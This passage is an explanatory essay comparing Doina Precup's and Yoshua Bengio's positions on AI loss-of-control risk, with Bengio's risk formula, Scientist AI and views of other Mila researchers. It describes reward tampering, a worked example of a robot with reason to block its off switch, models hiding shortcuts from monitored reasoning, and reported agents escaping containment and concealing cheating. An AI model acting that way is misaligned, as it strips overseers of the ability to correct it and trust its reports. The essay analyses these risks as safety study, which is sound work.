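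The researchers tested the idea in a grid of rooms, a simulated landscape with puddles and three Atari games: Ms. Pac-Man, Amidar and Q*bert. When options were trained with the penalty, agents earned a less variable total reward and performed better where the rewards were naturally variable.

This property is useful in a warehouse robot but has little to do with loss of control. The cleaning robot's bin trick earns the same number of points every time. Once the robot has learned the routine, its errors are close to zero and the penalty disappears. Blocking its off switch could even make its rewards more predictable. The method protects against erratic results and assumes the reward itself is sound.

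If developers penalise a modern language model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning, it may learn to take the shortcuts without mentioning them.

### Her recent papers

Two papers from 2025 come closer to the problems of current agents. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, which Precup wrote with Mingde Zhao, Bengio and others, deals with agents that plan towards an imagined state they can never reach, such as the far side of a locked door when there is no key. The researchers add a separate component that learns from experience whether the agent can reach a target, and rejects the target if it can't. In their experiments, this reduced the pursuit of impossible targets and improved performance. The safety paper *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) cites it. But the method checks only whether a target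 is possible, so it wouldn't reject a target such as disabling an off switch if the agent could do it.

The other paper, *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, by André Barreto, Precup and colleagues, is about whose preferences a reward represents. Developers often train language models on a reward learned from people's choices between pairs of answers, and usually fit one reward to everyone. If 60 people out of 100 prefer short answers and 40 long ones, the model learns to give short answers to all of them. Barreto and colleagues instead learn a set of features that many people care about to different degrees, then estimate from a few examples how much weight a new user gives to each.

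Fitting a reward to one person's choices could make a system serve minorities better, which is consistent with Precup's older remarks about who has a voice in AI. It could also make the system better at telling people what they like to hear, since the reward will include that person's weaknesses. It leaves open what an agent should do when its user wants something that harms others.

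## How do her views compare with those of Bengio and other Mila researchers?

In 2017 Precup and Bengio publicly called for a ban on autonomous weapons in a letter they wrote together. Bengio now devotes himself to preventing loss of control over AI, and Precup has taken no known position on it. But comparing her statements from 2017 with his from 2026 would exaggerate the difference, because he says he didn't take the danger seriously around 2017 either.

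### How Bengio changed his mind

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to AI researchers, Bengio writes that for a long time he played down colleagues' arguments that they were building something unsafe. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would fix it in time. He now calls this "motivated reasoning" and says ChatGPT made it impossible to sustain.

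Bengio wrote this recollection to persuade others to follow him, but it fits what he said closer to the time. In his 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote that he used to expect superhuman AI in 20 to 100 years. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, he shortened his estimate to 5 to 20 years, with 95% confidence.

That June, Bengio argued in a public debate in Toronto that AI threatens human existence. Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, replied that people would find ways to make AI safe, as they had with other technologies (Snyder, 2023, *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?*). According to FIPA, a Canadian privacy association, Bengio said afterwards that he would probably move his research to safety or to harmless applications such as health care. Precup had worked on medical applications for years by then, but there is no sign that she chose them because they were harmless.

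### Breaking the risk into parts

Bengio's FAQ invites experts to put their own probabilities on four statements, assuming that society does not change its rules:

- **A:** Within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- **B:** If A is true, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- **C:** If A is true, someone will give it instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for instance with a strong goal of self-preservation.
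- **D:** If A happens, followed by B or C, existing defences will protect us.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. If someone answers 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B, 0.5 for C and 0.8 for D, the middle term is 0.7 and the risk is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2, or 7%. If they trusted our defences more and answered 0.98 for D, the risk would be 0.7%. The formula treats B and C as independent. If B and C tend to happen together, the middle term is smaller, though it can't fall below 0.5 with these answers.

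Bengio also claims that giving access to a thousandth as many people would cut the risk almost a thousandfold. Suppose the 0.7 comes from a million users who each pose the same small, independent risk. With only a thousand users, it falls to about 0.0012, and the overall risk falls from 7% to about 0.012%. This argument for limiting access holds only if the remaining users are no more dangerous than the rest.

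In September 2026, Bengio told a meeting at UN headquarters that serious risk arises when an AI has a misaligned goal, enough capability to pursue it and an environment that lets it act. If capabilities keep growing and alignment remains unsolved, he thinks it "almost certain" that some AIs will get past our defences, according to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026). They might do so by persuading a person to help, without breaking through any technical barrier.

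### Why an agent might protect itself

Bengio worries most about agents, the kind of system Precup studies. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent can acquire dangerous subgoals whatever goal people give it. Staying switched on and gaining power help with almost any task, so an agent that plans well may seek both. Precup and her co-authors had argued in *Reward is Enough* that maximizing a simple reward could require many abilities. Bengio's argument has the same form but concerns subgoals people would not want.

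They think a better reward does not remove the problem. An agent can learn a goal that happens to match the intended one during training, behave well there, and then act differently once it is in use. It might also take control of the reward itself, which researchers call reward tampering.

The cleaning robot from earlier shows why a robot that gains from tampering also has a reason to avoid being switched off. Suppose it can spend three steps breaking into the program that counts its points, then award itself 1 point on every later step, forever. With the same discounting, tampering is worth about 7.3, compared with about 6.5 for honest cleaning. But if the owner notices and switches the robot off after five of those points, tampering is worth only about 3.0. The robot must collect at least 22 of its self-awarded points for tampering to be worth more than cleaning, so it has a reason to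 stop the owner from switching it off before then.

Bengio and his co-authors cite a 2022 result that tampering combined with self-preservation is the best strategy for maximising reward, if the agent can carry it out. That result is about an ideal maximiser, whereas a trained network may never have discovered such a strategy. Developers also use rewards to adjust the network during training, rather than giving it rewards afterwards.

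Bengio discusses this gap in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026). He writes that a system trained by trial and error keeps behaving as if it were still being rewarded. He presents this as a hypothesis about observable behaviour and does not claim that the system has feelings or human-like intentions.

He adds a second cause, which is that language models first learn to imitate human writing, and that writing is full of examples of self-preservation. This cause doesn't apply to an agent that learns from reward alone, like the one in Precup's 1999 paper. So his explanation of why today's models misbehave is only partly a criticism of reinforcement learning.

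Some of what Bengio feared has now happened. He told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that AI agents had escaped containment to cheat on tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. These incidents are strong evidence that agents will break rules to complete a task, but weaker evidence of self-preservation, since an agent can break out to cheat on a test without trying to avoid being switched off.

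### Scientist AI and LawZero

Bengio's alternative is non-agentic AI, which is built to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. He and his co-authors call their design Scientist AI. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts account for uncertainty, so the answers are probabilities.

Two safeguards are meant to stop the system from acquiring goals. Its training objective doesn't depend on what its answers cause in the real world, so training doesn't reward it for changing events. People can also ask it to predict what would happen if it didn't exist or had no influence. Otherwise, its forecast of an election could sway voters and become self-fulfilling.

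The researchers want Scientist AI to speed up science, help build more capable AI safely and act as a guardrail on agents. For example, if an agent running a chemical plant proposed to open a valve, the guardrail would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if that probability was above a limit people had set.

That limit would have to account for the number of actions. If an agent takes a million actions and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. The guardrail would also need reliable estimates of very small probabilities in situations unlike its training data, where predictions are hardest to check.

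A person can also turn a good predictor into something close to an agent by asking it which of a thousand plans is most likely to succeed, then carrying out that plan. Bengio noted in his FAQ that programmers had easily given ChatGPT goals with a tool called Auto-GPT. The safeguards that keep Scientist AI from having its own goals don't determine who may use it or for what. Critics also doubt that it can be ready in time, because the leading companies are advancing quickly and spending heavily.

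Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build the system. When LawZero launched in June 2025, Fortune reported that it had raised $30 million. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) gives $40 million, which is about the same amount if the figure is in Canadian dollars. Canada and Germany have since given it CAN$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). By July 2026, LawZero had produced a formal safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) for a non-agentic AI that can monitor and block other models, according to Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI*.

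The work has made him more hopeful. He told Fortune in January 2026 that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year, and in an April conversation with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that changing the training objective could build honesty into AI. Yet on 24 November CBS News quoted him as saying "we're racing towards huge dangers". These statements are compatible because he thinks a safe design exists but fears that companies will build something dangerous before it is ready.

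### The contrary case from Mila

Three of Bengio's Mila colleagues, Blake Richards, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar, disagreed with him in print soon after the extinction statement of May 2023. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which they wrote with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is possible but very unlikely, and that preventing it should not be a global priority. Richards teaches at McGill, like Precup, and Lajoie and Sridhar are at the University of Montreal.

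They begin by saying that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment. They write that none of these applies to AI as it stands. People supply AI with its chips and electricity, so a superintelligence would presumably want to keep them alive. It could do without people only if mining, shipping, chip factories and power plants all ran themselves. Robotics is advancing much more slowly than software, and people could intervene at each step towards such an economy.

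This is a better argument against extinction than against loss of control. A system that needs people to run power stations has a reason to keep them alive and working, but not necessarily to obey them. It could still resist correction, or pay and deceive the people it depends on. Richards and colleagues propose public education and better tools against deception to counter manipulation. Those would help most against tricks that people can learn to recognise.

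The checkpoints also work only if people notice them and are willing to stop. A company that has automated half its operations may see a chance to save money by automating the rest, rather than a warning. Bengio makes the related point in his FAQ that governments adapt slowly and should therefore prepare before the danger is clear.

The four authors also compare the fear of extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If a harm is infinite, any probability above zero outweighs every other concern. They point out that a large asteroid could end civilisation, but governments spend little on deflecting asteroids because a strike is improbable.

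Bengio's calculation works without assuming that a catastrophe would be infinitely bad. By the standards people apply to floods or epidemics, a 7% chance of catastrophe would justify a great deal of effort, whereas one chance in ten million might not. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the probabilities, and the essay gives no figure for "extremely unlikely".

Their last argument is that attention, money and time for making laws are limited, so prioritizing extinction risk could draw them away from surveillance, biased decisions, disinformation and harm to workers. It could also lead to bad rules, such as limits on publishing AI models, which might make the industry less transparent and protect monopolies.

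Bengio told the podcast Obsolete that the choice between present and future harms is a false one. He is clearly right in some cases. For example, a duty to report serious incidents would expose biased systems as well as uncontrollable ones. But grant money spent on research into present harms can't also fund research into future ones, so part of the conflict is real.

Both sides of the debate about extinction can accept the 2017 letter on weapons. Richards and colleagues write that people should do everything they can to stop governments from building autonomous weapons capable of mass destruction, whether or not superintelligence is involved. Precup's part in the letter therefore doesn't show which side she would take.

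### Pineau, Larochelle and Krueger

Joelle Pineau, another McGill professor and Mila member, is best known in this debate for defending openness. In May 2022, when Meta shared its OPT-175B language model with outside researchers, Pineau, then one of the heads of its AI research, told MIT Technology Review that letting others scrutinise the work was an important part of research. Her comment fits the concern for transparency in the Noema article, but it predates ChatGPT and does not address loss of control.

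Hugo Larochelle, who formerly led Google's AI lab in Montreal, became Mila's scientific director in September 2025. According to World Press Freedom Canada, he took on the job "with deep enthusiasm and a sense of duty" and said that Mila's work leads to scientific breakthroughs and contributes to society. The organisation adds, in its own words, that Mila's duty includes limiting AI's short- and long-term risks. That statement doesn't show how likely Larochelle thinks a catastrophe is.

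David Krueger goes further than Bengio. According to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he said in an interview after leaving the UK's AI Safety Institute in early 2024 that human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. He wants enforceable international limits on AI capabilities, and suggests that the most robust way to stop the AI race would be to stop making advanced AI chips.

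Mila's members thus range from those who think extinction is very unlikely to one who expects it by default, so we cannot infer Precup's position in that range from her membership.

### Where Precup and Bengio differ

Precup and Bengio differ most clearly on whether to build agents that pursue goals across many kinds of task. Precup says she aims to build general-purpose agents. Bengio wants developers to favour non-agentic systems, and accepts agents more readily if they are narrow or have a trustworthy guardrail. Precup has not said whether she would attach similar conditions to her agents. Despite this difference, Bengio co-authored her 2025 paper on agents that reject impossible targets.

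Precup's work and remarks suggest a concern with present harms. She has spoken about biased data, the shortage of women in AI and misuse by people. But she has not publicly ranked these above loss of control, and she made most of the remarks before the argument over which should come first began in 2023. Bengio's earlier statements were also about discrimination and the concentration of power. He still worries about both, so concern for present harms does not imply indifference to later ones.

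Their known views on government policy overlap only on autonomous weapons. Bengio has since gone much further, calling in his Security Council speech for licences for the most advanced AI, compulsory liability insurance, and proof to independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as to deploy. Safety in training matters because a dangerous agent could cause harm before its release. Precup's position on such restraints is unknown. Her support for a ban on autonomous weapons doesn't commit her to supporting licences for the companies that develop AI, including her employer.

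In an October 2026 letter, Bengio asked researchers who prioritise safety to leave the leading AI companies, though he said that he doesn't judge those who stay and that they have access to information outsiders lack. Precup still led Google DeepMind's Montreal office later that month, but far too little time had passed to treat that as her response. A researcher could also stay either because she disagrees with Bengio or because she thinks she can do more good from inside.

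### Why she may have said less

Her research focus is the best-supported explanation. Mila's *Portrait de Doina Precup* lists her subjects as medical machine learning, reinforcement learning, probabilistic models, molecular modelling and reasoning, with no mention of safety. This fits her recent interviews, which are mostly technical. Her focus can't be the whole explanation, though, because Bengio was not a safety researcher either when he began to speak out. Precup's work on what rewards can express is also closer to safety than Mila's list suggests.

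Her job at Google DeepMind is well documented, but there is no direct evidence that it keeps her quiet. Google employees have spoken on both sides. Hassabis and many of the company's staff have signed appeals about advanced AI, while Agüera y Arcas co-wrote the Noema essay. Employment may still affect people differently. A chief executive can speak more freely than a researcher who reports to one, and many people signed *Pacing the Frontier* anonymously.

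She may also think the risk is low. Richards, Lajoie and Sridhar show that some of her colleagues hold this view after careful thought, but none of her known statements shows that she does. Bengio spent years avoiding a conclusion that he now thinks the arguments already supported, so her silence may instead mean that she has not made up her mind.
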